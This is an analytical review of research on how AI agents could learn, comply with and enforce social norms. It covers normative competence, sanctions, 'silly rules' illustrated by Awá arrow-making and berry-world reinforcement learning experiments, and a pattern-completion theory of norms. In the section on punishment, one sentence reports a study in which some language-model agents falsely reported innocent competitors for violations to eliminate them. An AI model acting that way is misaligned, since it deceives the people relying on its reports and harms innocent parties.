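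### Normative competence

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell apply the account to AI agents that will do business on people's behalf. They define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviours prompted them, and adjust future actions. A competent agent can do this in an unfamiliar community, including one whose norms are changing.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell's formal model describes a community by how it classifies actions, how its members sanction violations, and how they behave as a result. The agent starts out uncertain about all three and updates its beliefs as it receives feedback. It is competent to within ε if, over a range of possible communities, its total reward comes within ε of what an agent that already knew the norms would get. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, no agent can reduce ε to zero. The researchers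 expect the norms of real communities to be easier to learn because these communities have many rules, possibly including arbitrary ones, and visible institutions.

A competent agent could still cross the lawn at night when nobody is watching. They therefore define normative compliance separately, as keeping to the community's classifications even when punishment is unlikely. They measure it by how many more punishable acts the agent commits than the community's members would in its place.

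They consider fixed lists of values, preferences or laws an inadequate target, because no list can cover every situation and communities keep revising their norms. In their example, an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a salesperson for one supplier sends e-mails with negative remarks about a racial group. One community might expect the agent to avoid that supplier, while another might consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business. Neither a general commitment to equality and free speech nor an average of people's preferences from the year before would settle the matter. They consider work on eliciting values and following laws worthwhile but not sufficient.

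One proposal is to create Model Specification Institutions, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards for AI agents and keep them up to date. Agents could train on examples that these bodies had classified, or consult them while working. For instance, a retailers' association might adopt a rule against giving in to political pressure. If an elected official urged a retailer's agent to drop a supplier who had opposed the official's re-election, the rule would settle the case. If the supplier had merely insulted a wealthy resident, the agent could send the question to a human jury or to a system that predicts a jury's decision.

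An agent could apply a written standard of this kind as rigidly as any other list, but the community could change this one, and agents could ask about doubtful cases before acting. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also want agents to help with enforcement, for example by refusing to deal with firms that ignore court orders. If agents replaced human business partners and didn't do this, firms would have less reason to obey the law.

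### Norms without punishment and punishment without norms

Some norms seem to need no punishment. *Human and nonhuman norms* defines norms as socially maintained patterns of conformity and makes no assumption about why individuals conform. Its examples include greeting people with a handshake in one community and a bow in another. Agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations also came to share norms without sanctions.

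Hadfield and Weingast can reasonably reply that effective punishment is rarely visible, since people avoid acts that they expect others to punish. They can also reasonably set aside conventions that people would follow anyway, such as driving on the same side of the road as everyone else, because their theory concerns rules that people have a reason to break. Their claim that guilt is a penalty and voluntary compliance is self-punishment is less convincing. If guilt counts, almost any norm that people follow against their interests involves punishment, and the theory becomes hard to distinguish from one that assumes people prefer to comply.

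Punishment can also express a private dislike or serve a private interest. Vinitsky and colleagues note that their agents could zap each other just to compete for food, and that the first pattern the classifiers learned may have been something like "zap anyone who might take a berry you can see". Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that some language-model agents reported innocent competitors for violations to get rid of them.

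On this account, looking at who punishes an act helps to distinguish a norm from a private preference. If people who have nothing to gain punish the same acts as the victims do, private interest is a poor explanation. A dislike that everyone shares is harder to rule out, because the same pattern would appear if each person were punishing for private reasons. The best evidence would be someone punishing an act that they personally don't mind, but this is hard to identify because people's private judgements are often hidden from others, as the buyers' are in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

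### Where the motive to punish comes from

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents punish in line with the group because the designers reward them for it. Their experiments therefore can't explain why anyone enforces norms when doing so is to their own disadvantage. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* makes an even stronger assumption, that agents have no choice about whether to sanction. It justifies this by assuming a further norm that requires group members to sanction.

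In Vinitsky and colleagues' model, the reward doesn't specify which acts to punish. The experiments show that a general motive to punish as others do can be enough to produce specific norms, including one for planting berries that no agent liked best. But that motive is itself a preference, so the model gives agents a taste for enforcing norms instead of a taste for complying with them.

Punishing people who fail to punish could provide the motive without any such taste. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed this solution and called a norm of punishing non-punishers a "metanorm". *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks* uses simulations and mathematical analysis to show that metanorms can sustain cooperation, but only under some conditions, such as suitable costs and benefits. Hadfield and Weingast exclude metanorms from their model because they see no independent reason for anyone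 to start punishing non-punishers.

Hadfield and Weingast's own explanation, that people punish to show continued support for the classification, relies only on self-interest, but they proved it for a case with two buyers who both have to take part in the boycott. In a larger group, each person could leave the boycott to others, and they acknowledge that they did not model this. They expect that staying out would still hurt the person who does it, because others would take it as a sign that support for the rules was weakening. That seems plausible where people can notice one person's absence, but much less so among strangers in a city.

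## Why arbitrary rules might help a group enforce the important ones

People who rely on one another to punish violations need to know whether the others still would. Serious violations are a bad way to find out, because they may be rare and someone gets hurt if nobody responds. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue that arbitrary rules can provide the same information with less harm. If people still object when someone wears the wrong colour to a funeral, they would probably object to theft as well.

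### The Awá and their arrows

The Awá are a small group of hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each arrow is 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, to suit its owner's height. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep finished arrows warm in smoke unless they store them in the rafters. When a man dies, the others bury his arrows with him. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun.

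Smoking an arrow's shaft may make it harder and straighter, but smoking the feathers and keeping the arrows warm don't seem to improve them. An AI system that learned to make arrows through inverse reinforcement learning might infer what arrows are for and leave those steps out. Its arrows would fly just as well, but it would be breaking Awá norms.

The evidence that these are norms comes mainly from one man who makes his arrows differently. His arrows are 2.3 metres long and have brightly coloured feathers, which the Awá otherwise reserve for ritual headbands and bracelets. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. This suggests that the villagers punish people who break the arrow rules, but the ethnographers describe his arrows as one more sign that he is ceasing to be Awá. The villagers may be mocking him partly because he had already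 withdrawn from them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call arbitrary rules "silly rules". They define an important rule as one that directly and materially benefits someone else when a person follows it. A speed limit is an example, because drivers who keep to it make accidents less likely for others. Following a silly rule, such as covering one's head in public, has no such benefit.

The label "silly rules" is deliberately shocking, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. The Awá associate fire with masculinity and the divine, and bright feathers with spirits and ancestors. In *Ontology of the self and material culture*, Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal (2010) concluded from their fieldwork that neither practical function nor symbolism is enough to explain Awá arrow-making, which they consider part of what makes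 an Awá man who he is.

### A group that can't be sure who will punish

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model builds on Hadfield and Weingast's account, in which a group shares a classification of punishable acts and relies on its own members to punish them. In the model, some members are punishers, who punish every violation they see, and the rest never punish. Everyone knows all the rules, but nobody knows how many members are punishers.

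Each round has five steps:

1. Members decide whether to stay in the group or leave it for a payoff of zero.
2. The program pairs up those who stay and draws a rule at random for each pair.
3. Punishers pay a small cost, *c*, to signal that they would punish a violation.
4. One member of each pair becomes the victim and the other becomes the bystander.
5. An outsider, the "scofflaw", complies with the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.

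If the rule is important, the victim gains R when the scofflaw complies and loses R when the scofflaw doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing. In both cases the members learn whether they have met a punisher, and they use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of the proportion of punishers. Anyone who leaves the group never returns, because people outside it learn nothing that could change their minds.

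The density *d* is the probability that an interaction involves a silly rule. With *d* = 0.9, there are on average nine silly interactions for each important one. To make the comparison fair, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add the silly interactions to the important ones instead of replacing them, so that important ones come round just as often as before. This requires a change to the discount factor γ, which is the value of a reward in the next interaction relative to the same reward now:

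γ_*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and *d* = 0.9, the new discount factor is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The group now fits ten interactions into the time one used to take, so future rewards lose 1% of their value per interaction instead of 10%. If an important interaction is worth 1 on average, all future ones together are worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 without silly rules. With silly rules, only a tenth of interactions are important, but the total is still 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

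Apart from any loss from signalling, silly rules leave the value of membership unchanged and only give members more chances to learn it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling causes no loss, members lose nothing from uncertainty about enforcement in the limit as *d* approaches 1.

The proof considers a member who watches 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions and then decides permanently whether to stay. With *d* = 0.99, the member watches 10 interactions, of which 0.1 on average are important. With *d* = 0.9999, the member watches 100, of which 0.01 on average are important. As *d* rises, the member's estimate becomes more accurate while the risk of harm before the decision shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the member does as well as someone who knew the proportion of punishers from the start.

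### When silly rules helped the simulated groups

Because signalling usually has a cost, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations, with 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each combination of settings. They set R to 1, which made membership worthwhile, before signalling costs, if more than half of the agents were punishers. Each time step averaged one important interaction per agent, so a step with *d* = 0.9 averaged ten interactions per agent.

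In the first simulation, 60% of the agents were punishers, and all the agents were fairly sure of this. Their beliefs had the form Beta(30, 20), roughly what someone would believe after meeting 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules only did harm here. With the signal cost set at 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members.

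The collapse happens because punishers lose more by signalling than they gain from important interactions. An agent is the victim half the time, so with 60% punishers it gains 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 on average from each important interaction. Without silly rules, a punisher loses 0.02 to signalling per important interaction. With *d* = 0.9, it signals ten times per important interaction and loses 0.2, so it would do better to leave. Non-punishers lose nothing to signalling, so when the loss is large it drives away the punishers, whom the group most needs.

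The second simulation kept the same proportion of punishers but weakened the agents' beliefs to Beta(1.2, 0.8). The agents still estimated the proportion at 60%, but with much less confidence, as might happen after a rumour or an upheaval. An agent's estimate is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and each non-punisher it meets adds 1 to the second number. After three non-punishers in a row, the two beliefs give very different estimates:

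- Beta(30, 20) becomes Beta(30, 23), and the estimate falls from 60% to 57%.
- Beta(1.2, 0.8) becomes Beta(1.2, 3.8), and the estimate falls from 60% to 24%.

The confident agent still thinks membership is worthwhile, but the unsure one has reason to leave, even though the group is worth staying in. A run of three non-punishers isn't very unusual, since it happens about 6% of the time when 60% of agents are punishers.

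Silly rules reduce how much the unsure agent expects to lose while it gathers more observations. If it thinks only 24% of bystanders would protect it, it expects to lose 0.52 as the victim in an important interaction. Without silly rules, it therefore expects to lose 0.26 on average for each additional observation. With *d* = 0.9, only one interaction in ten is important, so the expected loss is 0.026 plus anything it loses by signalling.

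Where signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups with *d* = 0.9 still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules collapsed more often, and those that survived lost most of their members before they stabilised. Since a group counted as surviving if it had two members left, the average size is more informative than the survival rate.

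In a further simulation, the agents again had weak beliefs, but only 40% of them were punishers, so belonging to a group left them worse off. Each signal reduced an agent's payoff by 0.0005. The groups with many silly rules had mostly collapsed after a few time steps, while the others took much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore count quick collapse as a success. That judgement assumes that members can leave safely, which people often can't do when the group is their society.

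The simulations thus support the fairly narrow claim that silly rules help members distinguish an unfounded loss of confidence in enforcement from a real breakdown, without making anyone more willing to punish. The rules help only when enforcement is in doubt and they take little effort to enforce.

The result also depends on punishers punishing every kind of violation. In the model, someone who would object to bright feathers is certain to object to theft. If people enforced dress codes eagerly but ignored theft, silly rules would give false reassurance. The rules do not have to be completely arbitrary. A rule with tiny material stakes, such as returning a borrowed pencil, would reveal almost as much at almost as little risk, so the model is an argument for low-stakes rules that come up often, of which silly rules are the extreme case.

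### Learning to avoid a poisonous berry

The agents in those simulations already knew how to punish. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents that had to learn to punish by trial and error. A revised version appeared in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

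In each episode, eight agents from a population of twelve move around a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps and eat berries. The berries are plentiful and come in 24 kinds, each with its own colour. A berry is worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, each berry that agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it has difficulty learning which one caused the drop, which is known as a credit assignment problem.

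A taboo can solve the problem by making the bad consequence come sooner. An agent that eats a taboo berry gets a coloured mark that the other agents can see but it can't. The mark stays until another agent punishes the marked agent with a short-range beam. The payoffs depend on whether the target is marked.

| Target of the beam | Points for the punisher | Points for the target | Total for the group |
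|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Punishment always leaves the group with fewer points in the short run, and it benefits the group only if it teaches agents to avoid the poison. Leaving aside the poison's effects, an agent gains 4 points from eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if punished, so eating the berry stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11%.

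Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboos, populations where the poisonous berry was taboo (the "important rule"), and populations where a harmless berry was taboo as well (the "silly rule"). Agents started with random behaviour and no concept of a rule, and saw the world only as coloured pixels.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without taboos, but they did with one or two. After the early stages of learning, the agents with taboos also earned more in total than those without, even after subtracting losses from punishment.

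More surprisingly, populations with the extra, useless taboo earned more for a while than those with the important rule alone. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations in each condition. The populations with the extra taboo were ahead in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (*p* = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

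The order in which agents learned each behaviour suggests why. They first stopped punishing unmarked agents, which hurts everyone. Then they got better at punishing marked ones, and only later began to avoid taboo berries. Agents with two taboos committed more violations early on, which gave them more opportunities to practise punishing. Later in training, they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one taboo, although they had twice as many kinds to avoid.

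Skill at punishing also carries over from one rule to another. An agent has to chase the violator and aim the beam in the same way whichever berry the violator ate. Agents have to learn compliance separately for each taboo, because each one requires them to recognise a different berry. An extra rule therefore gives agents practice that helps them enforce all the rules, and reliable enforcement makes each rule easier to learn.

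### What the individual agents had learned

Behaviour in a group is hard to interpret because the agents react to one another. Köster and colleagues therefore copied agents at 20 points in training and placed each copy in a room that contained only a berry or a marked agent. They turned learning off and measured how soon the copy ate the berry or punished the marked agent, with a limit of 30 steps.

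Agents trained with the silly rule punished the marked agent more readily and avoided the poisonous berry more. They also avoided the harmless taboo berry, as expected if they had learned to avoid punishment rather than poison.

Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training ate less of the poison in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.86). The correlation was weaker among populations with the silly rule (−0.46) and could have been due to chance. Köster and colleagues point out that nearly all of these populations punished a lot and ate little poison, which leaves less variation to correlate.

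The 2020 version also reports that some populations with only the important rule learned to punish accurately but later went back to punishing unmarked agents, while none of those with the silly rule relapsed in this way. Such relapses are common in this kind of machine learning, and Köster and colleagues leave open what prevented them in the populations with the silly rule.

### Information and practice

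Both lines of research conclude that silly rules can help, but they describe different benefits. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, silly rules give agents information about how many others will punish, without changing the amount of punishing. In the berry world, the extra rule gives agents practice at punishing, which makes them better at it.

The two benefits would appear in different circumstances. When everyone knows that enforcement is reliable, more information about it doesn't help, but a child who has never corrected anyone could still gain from practice. Experienced adults who have just lost confidence in one another would need the information but not the practice. The berry experiments therefore don't confirm the earlier simulations, even though the 2020 version presents the experiments as support.

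Practice matters only where punishing is difficult. Agents that start with random movements need many attempts to learn to chase another agent and hit it with a beam. Köster and colleagues suggest that the beam could also stand for criticism or a raised eyebrow, but raising an eyebrow takes most people little practice. Practice could more plausibly help with the harder parts of enforcement, such as deciding when to object and objecting without starting a quarrel.

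The program also marks all violators in the same way, whichever berry they ate, so an agent never has to judge whether an act was wrong. Among people, a bystander has to recognise each kind of violation separately, and practice in spotting bright feathers wouldn't help anyone spot a dishonest trader. Part of enforcement would then have to be learned separately for each rule, as compliance is, and the gain from an extra rule would be smaller.

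### Rules and rewards that the designers supply

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the taboos and a large reward for enforcing them. Their experiments, like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, therefore can't explain why such a reward would exist.

Rewards for punishing violators have historical parallels. In medieval Iceland, a "law speaker" could publicly label acts as unlawful and juries could declare a violator an outlaw, but there were no public enforcers. Other people had to shun the outlaw and could take the outlaw's property without consequences. Most norms offer punishers no such tangible reward. Köster and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to punish what others punish, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents are, or that the reward may have begun with gratitude from victims.

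Reputation is another possible source. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes an experiment in which people entrusted more money to those who had paid to punish someone on another person's behalf. In the paper's simulation with language-model agents, punishment rates fell by 16% when nobody would know who had punished. But the simulated rates depended heavily on the set-up, since agents without distinct personalities punished every time. It is also unclear whether punishing a harmless act would earn the same trust, since doing so may look fussy.

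The gain also depended on the environment. Köster and colleagues expected silly rules to help more when there were more players, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect. They found this tendency in all three cases, but unevenly. When the number of players ranged from six to ten, for instance, the gain was largest with eight, the number in the main experiment. By the end of training, populations with the silly rule no longer earned significantly more than those without it, although they still avoided the poison better. A society that had already learned its important rules would be spending effort on enforcing silly ones without needing the practice, unless it had a steady supply of newcomers to teach.

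The three conditions also don't test whether the extra rule has to be silly. A taboo on a second poisonous berry would have given agents the same practice in punishing and also protected them from a real danger. The comparison shows that an extra harmless taboo can be better than none, but not that it is better than another useful rule.

Köster and colleagues define "important" more broadly than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who require a rule to directly benefit someone else. By that requirement, the taboo on the poisonous berry would itself be a silly rule, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it and the berries are too plentiful for the agents to compete over. Köster and colleagues count any rule that directly affects welfare as important, including one that protects people from their own mistakes.

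Nobody seems to have independently replicated the berry experiments. The 2020 and 2022 versions report the same main comparison, so they count as one result. Other researchers have built on the idea. Wynn and colleagues, for example, cite the stabilising role of silly norms as one reason for using invented norms to test language models.

### What people infer from one norm about another

Evidence from people is mainly about whether they treat how well one norm is upheld as a sign of how others are enforced. *Local norms of cheating and the cultural evolution of crime and punishment* (Schroeder, Pepper and Nettle, 2014) studied two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne, one fairly affluent and one with high unemployment and crime. In the study, 260 residents estimated how many of their neighbours would cheat on benefits, bus fares or taxes, then played a game in which one player could steal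 from a second, and a third could pay £2 to fine the thief £6.

Residents of both neighbourhoods disapproved of cheating to about the same degree, but those in the poorer one thought it was much more common. People who thought cheating was common were less likely to expect the third player to punish theft. In a second study, Schroeder and colleagues told some residents that cheating was uncommon in their area. In the poorer neighbourhood, this made residents more likely to expect punishment for theft.

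The residents used what they knew about one norm to predict the enforcement of another, which supports the step that the information argument most depends on. But cheating on taxes isn't a silly violation, and the residents learned how many people complied, not how many punished violators. People may well be less willing to use what they know about a dress code to predict how a rule against theft will be enforced.

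People could also comply with one norm because others comply with a different one, without thinking about punishment. Schroeder and colleagues describe field experiments in which litter or graffiti led more people to steal an envelope containing money. *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order* questions whether people in such places reason about their chances of getting caught, and considers another explanation, that signs of disorder weaken people's general goal of behaving appropriately. If that is right, silly rules carry a risk that neither simulation includes, because each added rule is another that people can visibly break.

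Other findings suggest that silly rules are less informative about enforcement. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic version, between 55% and 70% of the anonymous participants followed an arbitrary rule that cost them money. The scofflaws in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model comply only when a punisher is present, so their compliance reveals enforcement. When people follow arbitrary rules even without a punisher, an observer learns much less from their compliance about whether anyone would punish a violation.

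*Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* questions whether outsiders punish people for breaking a norm. In earlier experiments, people punished selfish players more when selfishness was rare. The paper notes that they may have done so because punishing selfish players costs less when there are few of them, and not because they disliked deviants. If outsiders respond to selfishness and not to deviance, their reaction to the wrong feathers is a poor guide to how they would react to theft.

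Customs of enforcement also differ between countries. Désilets and colleagues cite a survey of 57 countries in which people in Canada and the United States generally considered it more appropriate to do nothing about a norm violation than to punish it. In 26 of the countries, people preferred a verbal confrontation. Where people think it rude to correct others, they may ignore violations of silly rules even though they would act against serious ones. A newcomer could then wrongly conclude that nobody enforces any rules.

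Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, used a laboratory game in which each contribution to a common fund left both the contributor and the group worse off. When players could punish one another, they contributed more and earned less. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, found that wasteful contributions also rose when participants could reward one another. Practice in enforcement would presumably strengthen harmful norms as well as useful ones, so the gain in the berry world depends on the other rule there being a good one.

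### Whether offence counts as harm

The most obvious objection to the term "silly rule" is that violations upset people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that observers of a dress-code violation may be offended, but they count only material effects, so the victim of a silly violation loses nothing in their model. If offence counts as harm, many silly rules protect people from something unpleasant, and the distinction between silly and important rules is much less clear.

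Including offence would also change the model's results. Suppose that seeing a silly violation is a tenth as bad as suffering an important one. With *d* = 0.9, there are nine silly interactions for each important one, so together they put 90% as much at stake as the important one does. Members would still learn faster with more silly rules, but they could no longer do so with almost nothing at stake. Offence might still help the group by giving people a reason to punish.

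Defenders of the distinction can reply that the offence exists only because of the rule. Köster and colleagues make a similar point when they set aside effects that arise from a rule's social meaning. If the Awá had never reserved bright feathers for rituals, bright arrows would offend nobody, so avoiding offence can't explain why the rule arose.

This reply works for many rules but probably not for all. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that people tend to like the familiar and dislike the unexpected, and that much enforcement may amount to being unfriendly towards someone whose behaviour feels wrong. On that account, people could dislike a strange arrow before there was any rule about arrows. Why people take offence also matters little to a newcomer deciding how to behave today, since those who see the violation will be upset either way.

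### Other explanations for silly rules

Köster and colleagues discuss two older explanations. One is that silly rules are signals of group membership that take little effort and help people recognise others they can cooperate with. The Awá case fits this explanation well, since the man with the strange arrows appears to be losing his standing as an Awá.

The other explanation starts from how little people know about why their customs work. Cooks in some Latin American communities add ash when they prepare maize. Few can say why, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. People who can't tell which customs protect them are wise to keep them all, including the useless ones. Children copy even the irrelevant parts of what adults do, a habit known as over-imitation, and they may insist that others do the same.

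Köster and colleagues accept that both explanations account for some silly rules, but doubt that they explain why there are so many. They argue that if the rules were only badges or by-products, a society would do better with fewer of them, because it would have less to enforce. This argument is not very strong, because societies don't reliably get rid of wasteful customs. Useless norms became established among Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian agents, which didn't practise punishing or learn about enforcement from those norms. Silly rules could therefore be common without being useful.

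A benefit to the group also doesn't explain how a rule arose or why it lasts. Someone who ignored the silly rules and left the enforcement to others would save time and effort, so individual advantage could work against the rules. Köster and colleagues recognise this, so they suggest only that selection among groups might favour the general practice of punishing whatever the group classifies as punishable, and that silly rules help to teach that practice. Their simulation can't test this idea, because the reward for punishing never changes and no group replaces another.

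### Two mistakes a learner could make

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system could make two errors if it treated all rules alike. The first is misjudging which rules will hold elsewhere. Important rules tend to vary between places only for a reason, whereas silly rules can vary for any reason or none. A system that had learned one country's rules and ignored this difference would be too confident that the next country has the same dress code, and not confident enough that it has rules against speeding.

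The second error can arise when it is impractical to follow every rule. A system that treated all rules as equally important would presumably cut back on all of them equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that it keep to the important rules and compromise on the silly ones. For example, an ambulance crew should take more care to avoid pedestrians than to remove their shoes at the patient's door.

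That advice is hard to follow because a learner can't easily tell which rules are silly. Adding ash to maize looks like a pointless ritual, but a robot cook that skipped it to save time could make people ill. The advice is also based on a rule's material importance, while the community may judge importance differently. The Awá, for example, might forgive a poorly made arrow sooner than a brightly feathered one. To identify which rules it could safely relax, a system would need an estimate of each rule's practical effects and, as Malle and colleagues propose, evidence of how strongly people demand it.

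Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask whether machines should help to enforce silly rules. If many self-driving cars ignored the arbitrary customs of traffic, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether others still cared about the rules of the road. But machines that enforced these customs might make the customs rigid and less informative, because a robot programmed to object to every violation would reveal nothing about what the people nearby would do.

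## Norms first, preferences second: the pattern-completion theory

The agents in the berry experiments sought berries because their designers had made each one worth points. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, who worked on those experiments, has since helped develop a theory that doesn't rely on such rewards. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people decide by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. Roughly, a person works out what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and does it. In this theory, preferences result from this process instead of driving it.

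The theory starts with adults who have already absorbed a culture, and represents each of them with a language model trained on human writing. Leibo and colleagues accept that it therefore explains less about how children acquire a culture. They use self-posed questions to model how the brain brings information together, and don't claim that people literally ask themselves these questions.

### How Alice chooses a piece of fruit

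The model of a person has three parts. A memory stores records of past events as text, a workspace holds whatever is relevant to the current decision, and a pattern-completion network predicts how a text will continue. In Leibo and colleagues' main example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table.

1. The observation enters her workspace as a sentence.
2. The model searches her memory for relevant records, and finds that Alice is hungry and that she likes apples.
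3. It turns the contents of the workspace into a prompt that ends by asking what Alice does next.
4. The network continues the text. The likely continuation is that Alice eats the apple, and this prediction becomes her action.
5. The whole episode goes into her memory, where it can influence later decisions.

In symbols, the model draws the action *a* from a probability distribution

*a* ~ p( · | *o*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ)

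where *o* is the observation and each *z* is a piece of text in the workspace. No term in the formula measures how good an outcome is.

Other memories would change the result. If Alice remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden has a similar but likely stronger effect, and it will come up in many other situations involving apples. A norm in this model therefore makes some continuations less probable, rather than removing an option or acting as a penalty that the agent subtracts from a reward.

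The model can also answer other questions before it chooses an action. If the first question is how long it is until Alice's next meal, and the answer is that she has a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing. Leibo and colleagues call a sequence of such questions a decision logic. One sequence is "What are the options?", "What would follow from each?" and "Which has the highest expected value?" Another, which they take from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, is "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does such a person do in such a situation?" Leibo and colleagues think the second sequence describes most everyday behaviour better.

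### Convention, sanction and norm

Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. People answer the phone with "hello" because others do, although another word would work just as well. A technique that people copy because it gives better results is not a convention.

To make this precise, Leibo and colleagues imagine an experimenter editing the memories of a person who remembers a hundred phone calls that began with "hello". The experimenter changes a fraction *f* of the greetings to "duck duck duck". If the person is sensitive to convention, the probability of answering "duck duck duck" rises with *f*, and it exceeds the probability of "hello" once all the memories have changed. The smallest *f* that raises the probability of the new greeting above a chosen level measures the weight of precedent. If it takes 60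 altered memories to raise that probability above 50%, the weight at that level is 0.6.

Conventions also differ in scope, from narrow ones, such as a family's way of celebrating birthdays, to generic ones that hold among strangers across a society.

A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval. In most of the models described so far, a sanction subtracts something from the violator's reward. Here it is a piece of information, and it affects everyone who hears of it. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister will probably never know, but your friend's idea of how a prime minister should behave may shift. The 2026 paper expresses this as a reversal of probabilities. In context *c*, action *a*′ is more probable than *a* until someone adds the sanction *s*:

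p(*a*′ | *c*) > p(*a* | *c*), but p(*a*′ | *c*, *s*) < p(*a* | *c*, *s*)

This formula is broader than the verbal definition. If a friend mentions that the apple has a worm in it, Alice will probably switch to the banana, even though the friend isn't disapproving of anything. The formula must be combined with a way to recognise disapproval, which according to Leibo and colleagues is itself largely a matter of convention.

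A behaviour is normative when a generic convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. This convention is about approval, and the behaviour itself may or may not also be conventional. Driving on the correct side of the road is both a norm and a convention. Making bolts to fit existing nuts is a convention but not a norm, because manufacturers follow precedent and would do so without anyone's disapproval. Skilful woodworking can be a norm without being a convention, because others encourage it but woodworkers also judge their work by whether the furniture is stable.

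This is close to Hadfield and Weingast's account, in which a norm is a shared classification of punishable acts, but the two accounts differ on why people punish. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers join a boycott to protect their future deliveries, whereas Leibo and colleagues' actors sanction an act because they remember others sanctioning it.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations with established norms will tend to keep them, and that newcomers will adopt them after observing sanctions. The second conjecture assumes that newcomers can recognise sanctions. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood.

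### Norms that people can state and norms that they can't

Explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, are norms people can state as rules in a shared language. Implicit norms are hard to state this way. For example, people in the same culture largely agree on when someone is standing too close in conversation or has left too small a tip, but they would give different answers if asked for the rule.

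In the model, a new explicit norm is a text in memory, and it affects behaviour only when something brings it into the workspace. An implicit norm is part of the network's weights, the numerical settings that determine its predictions, so it works without being recalled. A rule that people follow often enough can move from memory into the weights, a process called consolidation. Deleting the memory of a rule would remove its influence only before consolidation. The 2024 paper uses this to explain how people might at first obey a new law only when an enforcer is nearby, and later obey it even when alone.

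When an explicit norm and an implicit norm conflict in private, Leibo and colleagues expect people to follow the implicit one, because arguments have little effect on it. Someone who feels obliged to help poor people far away may feel less obliged after reasoning that much richer people give nothing. But many people who think it wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag still think so after every reason they offer has failed. In public, the outcome depends more on which violation would bring the more certain or severe sanction.

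The theory therefore counts much behaviour as norm-following that Malle and colleagues would exclude, because they require an agent to know the norm. For example, someone may keep the customary distance in conversation without knowing that the custom exists.

### Where preferences come from

Economists and designers of reinforcement learners usually specify what an agent wants before they work out what it will do. Leibo and colleagues object that this does not explain why people want what they want. In a reply to critics on the forum LessWrong, Leibo gives the example of someone who grows up hearing rock music at home, goes to rock concerts with friends and rarely hears classical music. When the model summarises these memories to describe what kind of person this is, it produces the statement that they like rock. That statement then enters the workspace whenever they choose music, which makes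 them more likely to choose rock and so adds more such memories.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a similar point about morality. He thought people approve of monogamy mainly because they live in a monogamous society, not the other way round.

Leibo and colleagues' more careful position is that norms and preferences both arise from learned patterns, most of which come from other people. "Preferences derive from norms" is therefore slightly too strong a summary of the theory. The music example involves no norm by their definition, because nobody in it approves or disapproves of anything. They also allow for influences that aren't social, such as learning that fire burns, though they think individual trial and error explains little of what people do.

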